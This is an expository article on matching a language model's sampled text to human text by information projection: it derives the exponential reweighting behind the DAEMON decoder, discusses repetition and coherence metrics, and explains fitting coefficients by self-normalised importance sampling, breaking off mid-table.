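# Matching a language model's outputs to human text by constraining average metrics: information projection, energy-based reweighting and sampling

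## How sampled text differs from human text, and the metrics that measure it

A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next, given the words so far. Decoding is the procedure that turns those probabilities into text. The simplest decoding procedures work surprisingly badly, as some produce loops and others produce text that wanders off its subject. Averages over many such texts, such as how often phrases recur or how predictable the words are, differ visibly from the same averages over human writing.

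Most remedies change how a program picks the next word. One alternative, information projection, works on whole texts. Among the distributions whose average scores equal those of human text, it looks for the one nearest to the model's own. *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in a decoding method called DAEMON.

### Probabilities of whole texts

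Models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An autoregressive model gives a next-token distribution for every possible beginning. The probability of a whole text x, made of tokens x₁ to x_T, is then a product, with each token's probability depending on the tokens before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1})

If the three tokens of a text have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the text has probability 1/64. To draw a text, a program samples the first token from the model's distribution, appends it, uses the model to compute the next distribution, and repeats until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) call this ancestral sampling in *Locally Typical Sampling*; it is also known as pure sampling. Each text x is drawn with exactly the probability p(x), so any fault in the samples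 comes from the model's distribution, not from the sampling method. In the usual experiment, the text starts with a human-written prefix and the model generates only the continuation.

Training lowers the model's loss on human text. The loss is the average, over tokens, of −log of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For the three tokens above, it is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3 = 1.39, using natural logarithms. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Here it is 4, the same as if the model had faced four equally likely tokens at each step.

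The KL divergence D(q||p) measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p. It is the average of log q(x)/p(x) over texts x drawn from q. Suppose there are only two texts, and q gives each probability 1/2 while p gives them 3/4 and 1/4. Then D(q||p) = ½ log(2/3) + ½ log 2 = 0.14. The order of the arguments matters. In this example D(p||q) is 0.13, which is close to D(q||p). But if q can produce a text that has probability zero under p, D(q||p) is infinite, while D(p||q) may still be small.

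The loss of a model p is the average of −log p(x) over human texts. It equals the entropy of p_d, the distribution of human text, plus the divergence D(p_d||p). The entropy measures how unpredictable human text is and does not depend on the model, so training in effect reduces the divergence.

### An unreliable tail and a repetitive peak

Under that training objective, a model incurs an infinite loss if it gives zero probability to a token that appears in human text, so it learns to give every token a little probability. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) therefore treats a model's next-token distribution as a mixture of the true distribution and a small share of a nearly uniform one. This is an idealisation, but it accounts for the first of the two faults. The uniform share adds little to the loss, and any single token in it is very improbable.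 But there are tens of thousands of these tokens, so together they are sampled often enough to matter.

If one draw in a hundred lands on a token that makes no sense in its place, a passage of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one. The bad token also affects the rest of the passage, because the model conditions every later prediction on it. Hewitt and colleagues show an extreme case with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four by counting. When this model is smoothed with a uniform distribution, it generates nonsense as soon as one draw falls outside the sequences it has counted.

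Neural models degrade more gently. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) estimated that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had an average of 23.7 plausible next words on human text and 61.2 in its own long generations. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of such degraded text. Asked to continue a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 Large under pure sampling wrote about cattle named "Bolivian Cavalleros" and included the line "Lunch, marge."

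The second fault is repetition, which appears when a decoder avoids improbable tokens and searches for the most probable text. On the same unicorn prompt, a search for high-probability text returned the name of a Mexican university over and over. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) reports that when the model always took the most probable next token, 43% of the n-grams (sequences of n consecutive tokens) in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a repeated phrase rose with each repetition, for the vast majority of phrases they tried.

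Even a good model's most probable text is bad, because the most probable sequence can be very unlike a typical one. The standard illustration, from Meister and colleagues, is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of a hundred flips is all heads, but nearly all sequences have around sixty. Human text resembles these typical sequences. It contains many moderately surprising words, and its probability under the model is well below that of the loops.

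The coin example explains why the most probable text is untypical, but not why models assign so much probability to repetitive loops. Researchers disagree about the cause. Welleck and colleagues attribute it to the training objective. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that it lies in language itself, since people avoid stating the obvious and a model that predicts one word at a time has trouble capturing this. Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, point to the model's internal representations of tokens, which are nearly all alike in GPT-2. A method that corrects averages can work without knowing the cause, since it needs only a measurement of the excess repetition.

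Newer models still repeat themselves. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if some 30-gram occurred at least 20 times. They varied the temperature, a setting that sharpens the next-token distribution when below 1 and flattens it when above 1. At low temperature, 76% of responses looped for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 37% for a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. Several instruction-tuned models that don't write out long reasoning looped little.

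According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's documentation recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent loops and incoherence, and Qwen3's documentation warns against always choosing the most likely token. Pipis and colleagues regard a higher temperature as a stopgap because it largely eliminates the loops but leaves the smaller models' responses much longer than necessary.

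### How decoding methods respond

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search extends several partial texts in parallel and returns the most probable complete text it finds. Both methods favor the model's most probable texts, which are repetitive.

Truncation methods address the tail of the next-token distribution by setting the probabilities of all but a short list of tokens to zero, rescaling the rest, and sampling from them. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, introduced by Holtzman and colleagues, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen p, so the list grows when many continuations are plausible. Locally typical sampling, introduced by Meister and colleagues, ranks tokens by how close their surprisal (−log of the probability) is to the distribution's average surprisal, and keeps the closest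 ones until their probabilities add up to at least τ.

If five tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04, top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps the first two, and nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the first three. The average surprisal is 1.24 nats. The second token's surprisal, 1.20 nats, is closest to that average, so typical sampling with τ = 0.2 keeps only that token and discards even the most probable one.

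Two more recent methods search for high-scoring text, with a term in the score that counts against loops. Contrastive decoding, from Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, scores a token by its log-probability under a large model minus its log-probability under a small one, on the ground that small models repeat and drift more. It considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability, since otherwise an absurd token that the small model finds even more absurd could win. Contrastive search, from Su and colleagues, takes the few most probable tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

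(1 − α) · p(v | context) − α · (greatest similarity between v and any earlier token)

where the similarity compares the model's internal representations and α sets the strength of the penalty. In the comparison that Ji and colleagues ran, the samplers were generally weak on coherence and the searchers on variety or information content. Their diagnosis is that each method treats one end of the probability range and leaves the other alone.

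### The metrics

Each average to be corrected is the average of a metric, a function f that assigns one number to a whole text. Ji and colleagues use nine metrics, which fall into five kinds.

Sequence repetition, which goes back to Welleck and colleagues, is the share of n-grams in a text that are duplicates:

SEQ-REP-n = 100 × (1 − distinct n-grams / all n-grams), for n = 2, 3 and 4

With each word as a token, "the cat sat the cat sat" has five 2-grams: the cat, cat sat, sat the, the cat, cat sat. Three are distinct, so SEQ-REP-2 = 100 × (1 − 3/5) = 40. It has four 3-grams, three of them distinct because "the cat sat" occurs twice, so SEQ-REP-3 = 100 × (1 − 3/4) = 25. The three 4-grams all differ, so SEQ-REP-4 = 0.

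Diversity combines the three repetition scores into one number that falls as repetition rises:

DIV = 100 × (1 − SEQ-REP-2/100) × (1 − SEQ-REP-3/100) × (1 − SEQ-REP-4/100)

For the cat text this is 100 × 0.6 × 0.75 × 1 = 45. (Ji and colleagues print the formula without the divisions by 100, which cannot be what they computed; Su and colleagues print it with them.)

Token repetition looks at single tokens within a window:

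TOK-REP-l = 100 × (tokens that also occur among the l tokens before them) / (all tokens), for l = 8, 16 and 32

The last three of the six tokens in the cat text have occurred before, so TOK-REP-8 = 50. This score is never near zero in ordinary English, because words such as "the" recur often.

Coherence measures whether the continuation stays on the subject of the prefix. It relies on a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a sentence so that sentences of similar meaning get lists pointing in similar directions. The embedding model is SimCSE, from Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*. With u for the embedding of the prefix and v for that of the continuation,

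COH = 100 × cos(u, v) = 100 × (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

If embeddings had only two entries, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) would give a coherence of 60. The score measures little besides shared topic, so a continuation can contradict its prefix and still score high.

The last metric is information content, the exponential of the entropy rate:

e^ENT = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p_LM(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1}))

The sum runs over the T tokens of the text, and p_LM is the same scoring model whichever model wrote the text. Ji and colleagues use GPT-2 XL in their experiments. An entropy rate is strictly a property of a distribution, but for a single text the formula gives the text's perplexity under the scoring model, which is again 4 for the three-token example from earlier. The more predictable the text, the lower the value.

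### Why the human average is the aim

A more extreme value of any of these scores does not always mean better text. A string of random words has a diversity close to 100. Greedy decoding scores well on coherence, as Li and colleagues observe, because repeating a sentence forever keeps the text on topic. Banning repeated n-grams, a common fix in dialogue systems, also removes the repetition that people produce naturally.

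Generated text differs most clearly from human text in its information content. Holtzman and colleagues measured perplexities under GPT-2 Large of 12.38 for human text, 1.48 for beam search and 22.73 for pure sampling. Human text thus falls between the repetitive loops of beam search and the gibberish of pure sampling. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) proposes that people perceive a text as human-like when it carries about as much information as the average human text. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) shows the same pattern within single generations. The entropy of the next-token distribution collapses as a text falls into a loop and rises as it turns to gibberish.

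Text can match a human average without resembling human text. For example, a generator that produced repetitive loops half the time and gibberish the other half could match the human mean for information content exactly. Using several metrics at once makes such matches less likely, as does requiring the corrected distribution to stay close to the base model, the pretrained model whose text needs correcting.

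Tuning an existing decoder can sometimes match the human average on one score. With the right p, for example, nucleus sampling matches human perplexity quite well. But the scores are computed on finished texts, and a decoder chooses each token before the rest of the text exists. Whether a token begins a loop depends on the tokens that follow it. Neither k nor p directly specifies targets such as a diversity of 92.5 and a coherence of 62.3, the human averages that Ji and colleagues measured on Wikipedia articles, and changing either setting changes all the scores at once. Li and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they defined their contrastive objective for whole texts, found it intractable to optimise, and broke it up into token scores.

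Better next-token prediction does not guarantee the averages either. Braverman and colleagues make this precise with a standard inequality. If a metric lies between 0 and B, its average under the model differs from its human average by at most

B × √(2 D(p_d||p))

where the divergence is over whole texts and so adds up token by token. An excellent model might lose only 0.01 per token. Over 256 tokens that makes 2.56, and the bound becomes 2.26 × B, which is no constraint at all, since two averages between 0 and B can never differ by more than B. This is a worst case, but the rise in GPT-2's generations from 23.7 to 61.2 shows that large gaps do occur in practice.

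### A score for sets of texts

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), a widely used measure that is not among the nine listed, compares a set of machine texts with a set of human texts. It embeds every text, clusters all the embeddings together, and computes the share of each set that falls into each cluster. These shares form two histograms, P for the human texts and Q for the machine texts.

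D(Q||P) is large when the model writes text that people would not, and D(P||Q) is large when it fails to write text that people do. Either divergence can be infinite, so Pillutla and colleagues compute each histogram's divergence from mixtures λP + (1 − λ)Q, trace a curve as λ runs from 0 to 1, and report the area under it. The score is 1 when the two distributions are identical.

MAUVE has the advantage of penalising both errors, but it cannot serve as an f because it has no meaningful value for a single text. A set containing one text fills one cluster and leaves the others empty, so even flawless human prose would appear far from the human distribution. The projection requires a number for each text, both to take averages and to determine how much to raise or lower that text's probability. Ji and colleagues therefore use MAUVE only to evaluate the finished output.

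### The method in three steps

The first step is to set the targets by averaging each metric over a collection of human texts, which gives a list of numbers F, one per metric.

The second is to fit the coefficients. The projection multiplies the base model's probability of each text x by exp(−μ·f(x)), where f(x) lists the scores of x and μ holds one coefficient per metric. Fitting means finding the μ at which the averages under the new distribution equal F. Ji and colleagues do this once, on a small development set, before any text goes to a user.

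In the third step, sampling, the base model generates several complete continuations of a given prefix (25 in the main experiments). The program computes the nine scores for each continuation and returns one, chosen with probability proportional to exp(−μ·f(x)). The base model's parameters never change.

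## Matching average metrics as a projection, and the reweighted model it yields

The factor exp(−μ·f(x)) comes from requiring the corrected distribution to match the human averages while staying as close as possible to the base model.

### The problem, and a small case

Write f₁ to f_K for the metrics and F₁ to F_K for their human averages. Ji and colleagues look for the distribution q that minimises D(q||p) subject to

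Σ q(x) f_k(x) = F_k for every k

Σ q(x) = 1, and q(x) ≥ 0 for every text x

Every sum runs over all possible texts, so the unknown q is a list of probabilities, one per text. The problem allows any such list, whether or not a neural network could represent it. Ideally q would equal p_d, the distribution of human text. We don't know p_d, but we can estimate averages under p_d from a sample of human texts.

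Suppose 40% of the base model's texts loop, compared with 10% of human texts. We use a single metric, f(x), which is 1 if the text x loops and 0 if it doesn't. Its average is the share of texts that loop, so the average over human texts is F = 0.1.

This case needs no calculus, because the divergence splits into two parts. One part compares the shares of the two groups of texts, and the other compares the probabilities inside each group:

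D(q||p) = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × (divergence among looping texts) + 0.9 × (divergence among the others)

The constraint fixes the first two terms, which add up to 0.226 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The last two are never negative, and they are zero exactly when q keeps the base model's relative probabilities inside each group. So the solution multiplies the probability of every looping text by 0.1/0.4 = 1/4 and that of every other text by 0.9/0.6 = 3/2. Csiszár and Shields prove the same result for any division of the possible outcomes into groups in their tutorial *Information Theory and Statistics* (2004).

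The probability of a looping text relative to an ordinary one is therefore 1/4 ÷ 3/2 = 1/6 of what it was. If two looping texts had probabilities 0.02 and 0.01 before, they now have 0.005 and 0.0025, so the first is still twice as likely as the second. A decoder could also reach 10% by discarding half of the ordinary texts, by probability, and tripling the probabilities of the other half. Its KL divergence from the original model would then be 0.850 nats, which is 0.624 more than with the reweighting, with no further reduction in looping.

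### Deriving the formula

Most metrics take many values, and a constraint on the average doesn't fix how many texts have each score. The general solution uses the method of Lagrange multipliers, which multiplies each constraint by an unknown number, adds it to the objective, and finds the point where the total has zero slope.

With μ for the multipliers of the metrics and ν for that of the total probability, the function to study is

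L = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)) + μ·(Σ q(x) f(x) − F) + ν(Σ q(x) − 1)

Take one text x and vary only its probability q(x). The slope of q log(q/p) is log(q/p) + 1, and the other terms are linear in q(x), so the condition for zero slope is

log(q(x)/p(x)) + 1 + μ·f(x) + ν = 0

Solving for q(x) gives

q(x) = p(x) exp(−μ·f(x)) exp(−1 − ν)

The last factor is the same for every text. Its only job is to make the probabilities add to one, so it must equal 1/Z, where Z is the normalising constant:

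q(x) = p(x) exp(−μ·f(x)) / Z, with Z = Σ p(x) exp(−μ·f(x))

This is the reweighted model. The exponent μ·f(x) is called the energy E(x), a term from physics, where high-energy states are improbable. The remaining step is to find the coefficients μ that make the averages equal F.

In the looping example, Z = 0.4 exp(−μ) + 0.6, and the looping share is 0.4 exp(−μ)/Z. Setting that share to 0.1 gives exp(−μ) = 1/6, so μ = ln 6 ≈ 1.79 and Z = 2/3. Dividing the weights 1/6 and 1 by 2/3 returns the multipliers 1/4 and 3/2. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, work out the general yes/no case. For a base share b and a target t, their result is, in the sign convention used here,

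μ = ln( b(1 − t) / (t(1 − b)) )

The derivation above ignored the condition q(x) ≥ 0. Ji and colleagues include it by adding a multiplier for each text, and state the formula only for texts to which q gives positive probability. When finite coefficients exist, these extra multipliers are unnecessary. As q(x) approaches zero, the slope log(q(x)/p(x)) + 1 falls to minus infinity, so moving a small enough amount of probability onto an omitted text always lowers the divergence. If the base model can produce a text, q gives it zero probability only when the constraints require it.

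The solution is unique because D(q||p) is strictly convex in q (its graph curves upward everywhere). If two different distributions both met the constraints and tied for the smallest divergence, a half-and-half mixture of them would also meet the constraints, since a metric's average under the mixture is the mean of its averages under the two distributions. But by strict convexity, the mixture would have a smaller divergence than either, which contradicts the assumption that theirs was the smallest. Convexity also guarantees that the point of zero slope is the overall minimum.

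The coefficients need not be unique. Smith and colleagues point out that if a metric appears twice in the list, adding any amount to one copy's coefficient and subtracting it from the other's leaves the distribution unchanged. DAEMON's metrics are nearly redundant in a similar way, because when repetition is low, diversity is roughly 100 minus the sum of the three sequence-repetition scores. Quite different sets of coefficients can therefore give almost the same model.

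Ji and colleagues describe the coefficients as characterising each metric's contribution. That reading needs care even when the metrics don't overlap, because a coefficient's size depends on its metric's units. Scoring loops as 100 instead of 1 would shrink μ from 1.79 to 0.0179 without changing the reweighted model.

### Constraints on averages and constraints on every text

The 10% target applies to the whole collection, so it neither requires nor forbids looping in any particular text. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, call this a distributional constraint and contrast it with a pointwise constraint, which every text must satisfy. Their example combines the two by requiring that all texts be about sports and that half mention a female character.

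Both kinds fit the same mathematical form. For a feature that is 1 or 0, an average of 1 is possible only if every text scores 1, so a target of 1 is a requirement on each text. The projection then reduces to a filter. With b(x) = 1 for texts that pass and 0 for the rest, the solution is

q(x) = p(x) b(x) / Z

which is simply the base model conditioned on passing. No exponential appears in it.

In the looping example, the exponential weight approaches a filter as the target falls. A target of 1% needs μ = ln 66 ≈ 4.19, and 0.1% needs μ = ln 666 ≈ 6.50. At a target of zero, no finite μ is large enough, because exp(−μ) never reaches zero. A solution still exists, which removes the looping texts and multiplies the probabilities of the others by 1/0.6. Its divergence from the base model is ln(1/0.6) ≈ 0.511 nats, a little more than twice the divergence at the 10% target.

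When the two kinds of constraint occur together, the filter affects the other coefficients. Suppose 5% of the base model's texts are about sports, and 20% of those mention a woman. The solution discards every text that isn't about sports. It then has to raise the share of remaining texts that mention a woman from 20% to 50%, so it multiplies their weight by four relative to the others. How often the discarded texts mention women makes no difference. Khalifa and colleagues use the exact filter when all constraints are pointwise. For mixtures, they use a large but finite sports coefficient, which can approximate the solution as closely as desired.

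They also argue that ordinary reinforcement learning cannot impose a distributional constraint, because it maximises a reward computed on each text separately. A system that only minimises loops will push their rate towards 0%, and nothing in its objective makes it stop at 10%.

### What the averages leave free

The average fully determines the distribution of scores for a yes/no feature, but it determines much less for other metrics. Suppose that the information content of the base model's texts follows a bell curve with mean 30 and standard deviation 10, and that human texts have mean 23 and standard deviation 5. The projection sets μ = 0.07, which shifts the whole curve down to a mean of 23 but leaves the standard deviation at 10. The scores are still twice as spread out as the human ones, with too many dull texts and too many chaotic ones.

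Adding the squared score as a metric can fix this. Its average is 23² + 5² = 554 for the human texts, and constraining this average along with the mean score would narrow the curve to the human width. None of DAEMON's nine metrics is a squared score, so its constraints don't control spread directly. They also don't control how the metrics vary together, for example whether the most repetitive texts are also the most coherent.

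If two texts have the same score on every metric, the projection keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the base model. This holds even if one text contains a true statement and the other a false one.

The average also runs over all prefixes together, but users supply the prefixes, so Ji and colleagues reweight the continuations of each prefix separately, with the same μ throughout but a different normalising constant for each prefix. Suppose that half of all prefixes make the base model loop 80% of the time and the other half never do. The overall rate is again 40%, and the projection over whole texts again uses the weight 1/6. But it reaches 10% partly by reducing the share of loop-prone prefixes from 50% to 25%. When each prefix is reweighted separately, 40% of the continuations of those prefixes still loop, so if users keep supplying them half the time, the overall rate is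 20%.

The remedy is to hold the prefix frequencies fixed and minimise the average divergence of the continuations. The solution has the same exponential form with one shared μ, but the value of μ changes. In this case the looping texts need a weight of 1/16, which leaves loops in 20% of continuations for the troublesome prefixes and 10% overall. The coefficients are therefore right only for the mix of prefixes used to fit them.

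### Targets that are out of reach or on the edge

Some targets are impossible, such as having 120% of texts loop. Targets that are each possible alone can also conflict. For example, two yes/no features might be whether a text loops and whether it repeats some 4-gram. Every looping text repeats a 4-gram, so no distribution can have 10% of its texts loop while only 5% repeat a 4-gram.

Targets measured on one collection of human texts avoid this problem, because the collection itself attains them. Targets taken from different collections, or chosen by a designer, may not be attainable by any distribution. The distribution that attains the targets must also consist of texts the base model can produce. This condition is normally met, since a neural model gives every token a nonzero probability.

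A target can also lie on the edge of what is possible. If both targets in the 4-gram example are 10%, texts that repeat a 4-gram without looping must have probability zero, which no finite coefficients can achieve. The condition Smith and colleagues give for the exponential formula to hold exactly is that the target lies in the interior of the convex region formed by all possible lists of averages (strictly, the relative interior, which also covers regions made flat by redundant metrics). For one yes/no feature, the target must be strictly between 0 and 1.

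On the edge, a projection typically still exists but gives zero probability to some of the base model's texts, as Csiszár (1975) noted in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*. Khalifa and colleagues account for this by multiplying p(x) exp(−μ·f(x)) by an indicator. The indicator equals 1 if at least one distribution meeting the constraints, however far from p, gives x positive probability, and 0 otherwise.

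Edges matter in practice because targets are estimated from samples. Ji and colleagues use a development set of 512 texts. A fault that occurs in one human text out of 5,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in a set that size. A yes/no metric for the fault would then have a target of zero, and the projection would give zero probability to texts that people occasionally write. The human average for repeated 4-grams on Wikipedia, 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 100, is close to an edge but not on it.

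Another difficulty is that the projection may not exist if texts can be arbitrarily long. Suppose the metric is length, and the probability of a length n falls off only as a power of n. A distribution can raise the average by one token by giving probability 1/n to a text of length n. The KL divergence from the original model that this adds shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no distribution that meets the constraint attains the minimum. Csiszár's existence theorem excludes such cases by requiring that the coefficients for which Z is finite form an open set. With a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length, the number of texts is finite and the problem does not arise.

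### The choice of direction

Ji and colleagues minimise D(q||p) instead of D(p||q). They call D(q||p) the reverse divergence, while Khalifa and colleagues, who also minimise it, call it forward. Ji and colleagues argue that minimising D(q||p) is "mode-seeking", meaning that it concentrates q on the high-probability regions of p, whereas minimising D(p||q) would spread q over everything, including the unreliable tail. They consider truncation methods such as top-k sampling similar, since a truncated distribution has a finite D(q||p).

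The argument doesn't fit this problem well. The contrast it relies on arises when q has to come from a family too simple to match p. For example, if we fit a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks, minimising D(q||p) tends to pick one peak, while minimising D(p||q) tends to cover both. But the projection allows q to be any distribution, so without metric constraints both directions return p itself, including its tail.

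With finite coefficients, exp(−μ·f(x)) is always positive, so every text that the base model can produce remains possible. The tail can even grow. In the looping example, a nonsensical text that doesn't loop becomes 3/2 times as probable as before, just like a sensible one. Ji and colleagues prove that the solution covers every text that people might write, so it isn't mode-seeking. Their experiments do trim the tail, but they do so by drawing candidates at a temperature slightly below 1 (0.97 for Wikipedia, 0.99 for news), not by reweighting.

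Minimising D(p||q) under the same constraints leads to a different formula. The only term of D(p||q) that depends on q is −Σ p(x) log q(x), whose slope in q(x) is −p(x)/q(x). The condition for zero slope becomes

−p(x)/q(x) + μ·f(x) + ν = 0

so q(x) = p(x)/(ν + μ·f(x)). Multiplying the condition by q(x) and summing over all texts gives ν = 1 − μ·F, and therefore

q(x) = p(x) / (1 + μ·(f(x) − F))

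where μ must keep the denominator positive for every text. A reciprocal replaces the exponential.

In the looping example this changes nothing. With μ = 10/3, looping texts have the denominator 1 + 3 = 4 and the others 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, which gives the multipliers 1/4 and 3/2 once more. A single yes/no feature fixes the shares of both groups, and either divergence then leaves the inside of each group alone. The two solutions separate once a metric has three values. Let f count the loops in a text, and suppose the target average is 0.8 where the base model's is 1.2:

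| Loops in the text | Base model | Minimising D(q||p) | Minimising D(p||q) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.423 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.353 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.223 |

The reciprocal leaves more probability on the worst texts than the exponential does, and the gap widens with the score. If the base model also produced, very rarely, a text with ten loops, the exponential would divide its probability by about 512 and the reciprocal by only about 7. The direction therefore affects texts with extreme metric scores. Neither formula treats a text in the tail of p this way if its scores are unremarkable.

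One better reason to choose D(q||p) is that it can accommodate filters. If the target for loops is zero, every allowed q gives zero probability to some texts that p can produce. D(p||q) is then infinite for every allowed q and cannot rank them, whereas D(q||p) is minimized by the 0.511-nat solution. The comparison with truncation is sound only in that D(q||p) permits zeros, although it doesn't create them here.

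Another reason is that projections of this kind can be done in stages. If a developer projects onto nine constraints and later adds a tenth, projecting the reweighted model onto all ten gives the same answer as starting again from the base model. Csiszár and Shields state that among the f-divergences, a broad family that contains both directions, only D(q||p) has this property. This property follows from the Pythagorean identity, an equation between three divergences that also underlies DAEMON's guarantee about loss on human text. Smith and colleagues give the more practical reason that D(q||p) is tractable for several classes of generative model.

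### From statistical physics to language models

The oldest version of the problem has no base model. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that someone who knows only certain averages of a system should adopt the distribution with the greatest entropy that has those averages. As Khalifa and colleagues note, this is the projection with a uniform distribution in place of p, because the divergence from a uniform distribution is a constant minus the entropy. A uniform base would be useless for text, because nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish and constraining nine averages would not be enough to produce prose.

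Solomon Kullback's 1959 book, also called *Information Theory and Statistics*, allowed an arbitrary reference distribution. Csiszár credits it with the theorem that if a distribution of the exponential form meets the constraints, it minimises the divergence. The theorem does not establish whether a minimiser exists or whether every minimiser has this form.

Csiszár addressed both questions in 1975. Without using Lagrange multipliers, he treated the divergence as a kind of squared distance and the solution as the projection of a point onto a convex set, hence the name I-projection. He established when a projection exists and showed that, for finitely many constraints on averages, it must have the exponential form except on outcomes (here, texts) to which it assigns probability zero. He mentions that Nikolai Čencov had developed a geometry with the two arguments of the divergence reversed.

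Ronald Rosenfeld and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University introduced exponential models of whole sentences to language modelling. Earlier maximum entropy language models predicted each word from the words before it. In *Efficient sampling and feature selection in whole sentence maximum entropy language models*, Chen and Rosenfeld (1999) objected that such models often require too much computation and are poorly suited to properties of whole sentences. They instead treated a sentence as a "bag of features", where a feature can be anything a program can compute from the sentence.

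To find useful features, Zhu, Chen and Rosenfeld (1999), in *Linguistic features for whole sentence maximum entropy language models*, parsed the original training text and artificial text generated by a trigram model (which predicts each word from the previous two). They then computed how common each grammatical feature was in both. DAEMON compares human and machine averages in the same way. Rosenfeld, Chen and Zhu (2001), in *Whole-sentence exponential language models*, stated the approach in full. In their model, a sentence's probability is proportional to its probability under an initial model times the exponential of a weighted sum of its features.

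Khalifa and colleagues replaced the trigram model with GPT-2 and put pointwise and distributional constraints into one formula. Their goal was to control the generated text, for example by balancing the share of female characters. They trained a second network to imitate the solution because the formula alone gives no direct way to generate text. Ji and colleagues took their targets from human writing and their features from metrics already used to evaluate decoders. They also dropped the second network, so their method learns only nine coefficients.

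## Fitting the coefficients from samples

In the looping example, where 40% of the base model's texts loop and the target is 10%, a single equation gives the coefficient. With nine metrics, there is no such formula. The base model's exact averages are also unknown, because computing them would require summing over every possible text. The practical solution is to draw a sample of texts from the base model to approximate its distribution, then search for the coefficients μ that make the reweighted sample's averages match the human ones.

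### One sample, reweighted many times

The search needs an estimate of the average of f under the reweighted model q. Writing out q and Z turns this average into a ratio of two sums:

Σ q(x) f(x) = Σ p(x) exp(−μ·f(x)) f(x) / Σ p(x) exp(−μ·f(x))

Each sum is an average over texts from p, so the average over N sampled texts x₁ to x_N can replace it. With the weights w_i = exp(−μ·f(x_i)), the estimate is

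F̂(μ) = Σ w_i f(x_i) / Σ w_i

This is self-normalised importance sampling. The probabilities p(x_i) no longer appear because a text that is twice as probable is already sampled twice as often. The unknown Z no longer appears because the program divides by the sum of the weights instead. The estimate is slightly biased because it is a ratio of two noisy averages, but Ji and colleagues cite a result that the bias and the variance both shrink in proportion to 1/N.

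Suppose the sample has ten texts and four of them loop. At μ = 0 all weights are 1, and the estimated share of looping texts is 0.4. At μ = 1 each looping text weighs 0.37, and the estimate falls to 0.20. At μ = ln 6 ≈ 1.79 the four looping texts have a total weight of 4/6 and the other six have a total weight of 6, so the estimate is exactly 0.1. The same ten texts can be used for every value of μ.

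DAEMON's Algorithm 1 automates the search:

1. Choose starting values for μ.
2. Draw N texts from the base model and compute their metrics.
3. Compute the weights and the weighted averages F̂.
4. Measure how far F̂ is from the targets F, and move μ a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the error is small enough.

Ji and colleagues take their targets from 512 human development texts and typically draw the same number of machine texts. With nine metrics, steps 3 and 4 use a table of only 4,608 numbers. They update the coefficients with Adam, a form of gradient descent that scales each coefficient's update by the recent size of its gradient. The learning rate is 0.005, and the search stops at an error of 0.001. Thousands of updates take less than a minute.

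Generating the texts takes much longer than fitting the coefficients but happens only once. Ji and colleagues contrast this with tuning other decoders by grid search, which needs H × R rounds of generation for H settings with R trials each. The comparison slightly favors DAEMON, because users must still choose its temperature and number of candidates.

They also tried three kinds of starting point on Wikipedia text: all zeros, draws from a standard normal distribution, and uniform draws between 0 and 1. Five runs of each ended at almost the same coefficients. The five runs from zero would have been identical if they had used the same sampled texts, so the random seeds presumably changed the texts as well. If so, the result is evidence that the coefficients are stable across samples as well as starting points.

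### What to minimise

Algorithm 1 measures the error as the root mean squared relative error,

R(μ) = √( (1/K) Σ (1 − F̂_k/F_k)² )

where K is the number of metrics. Khalifa and colleagues had used nearly the same algorithm, with coefficients of the opposite sign, but minimised the plain squared error

S(μ) = Σ (F̂_k − F_k)²

and stopped when it fell below 0.01. If some μ meets every target, both errors are zero there, so the choice doesn't affect the ideal answer. It does affect which misses the search tolerates. With a single yes/no feature, a squared error of 0.01 allows a miss of ten percentage points, so a fit aimed at 50% could stop at 40%. On DAEMON's scales, which run to 100, the same threshold would be strict for coherence and loose for 4-gram repetition.

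Relative error removes the units but gives great weight to metrics with small targets. The table shows what a miss of 0.1 points amounts to, using the human averages on the test texts. (The fitted targets come from the development texts.)

| Metric | Human average | Relative error from a 0.1-point miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SEQ-REP-4, news | 0.29 | 34% |
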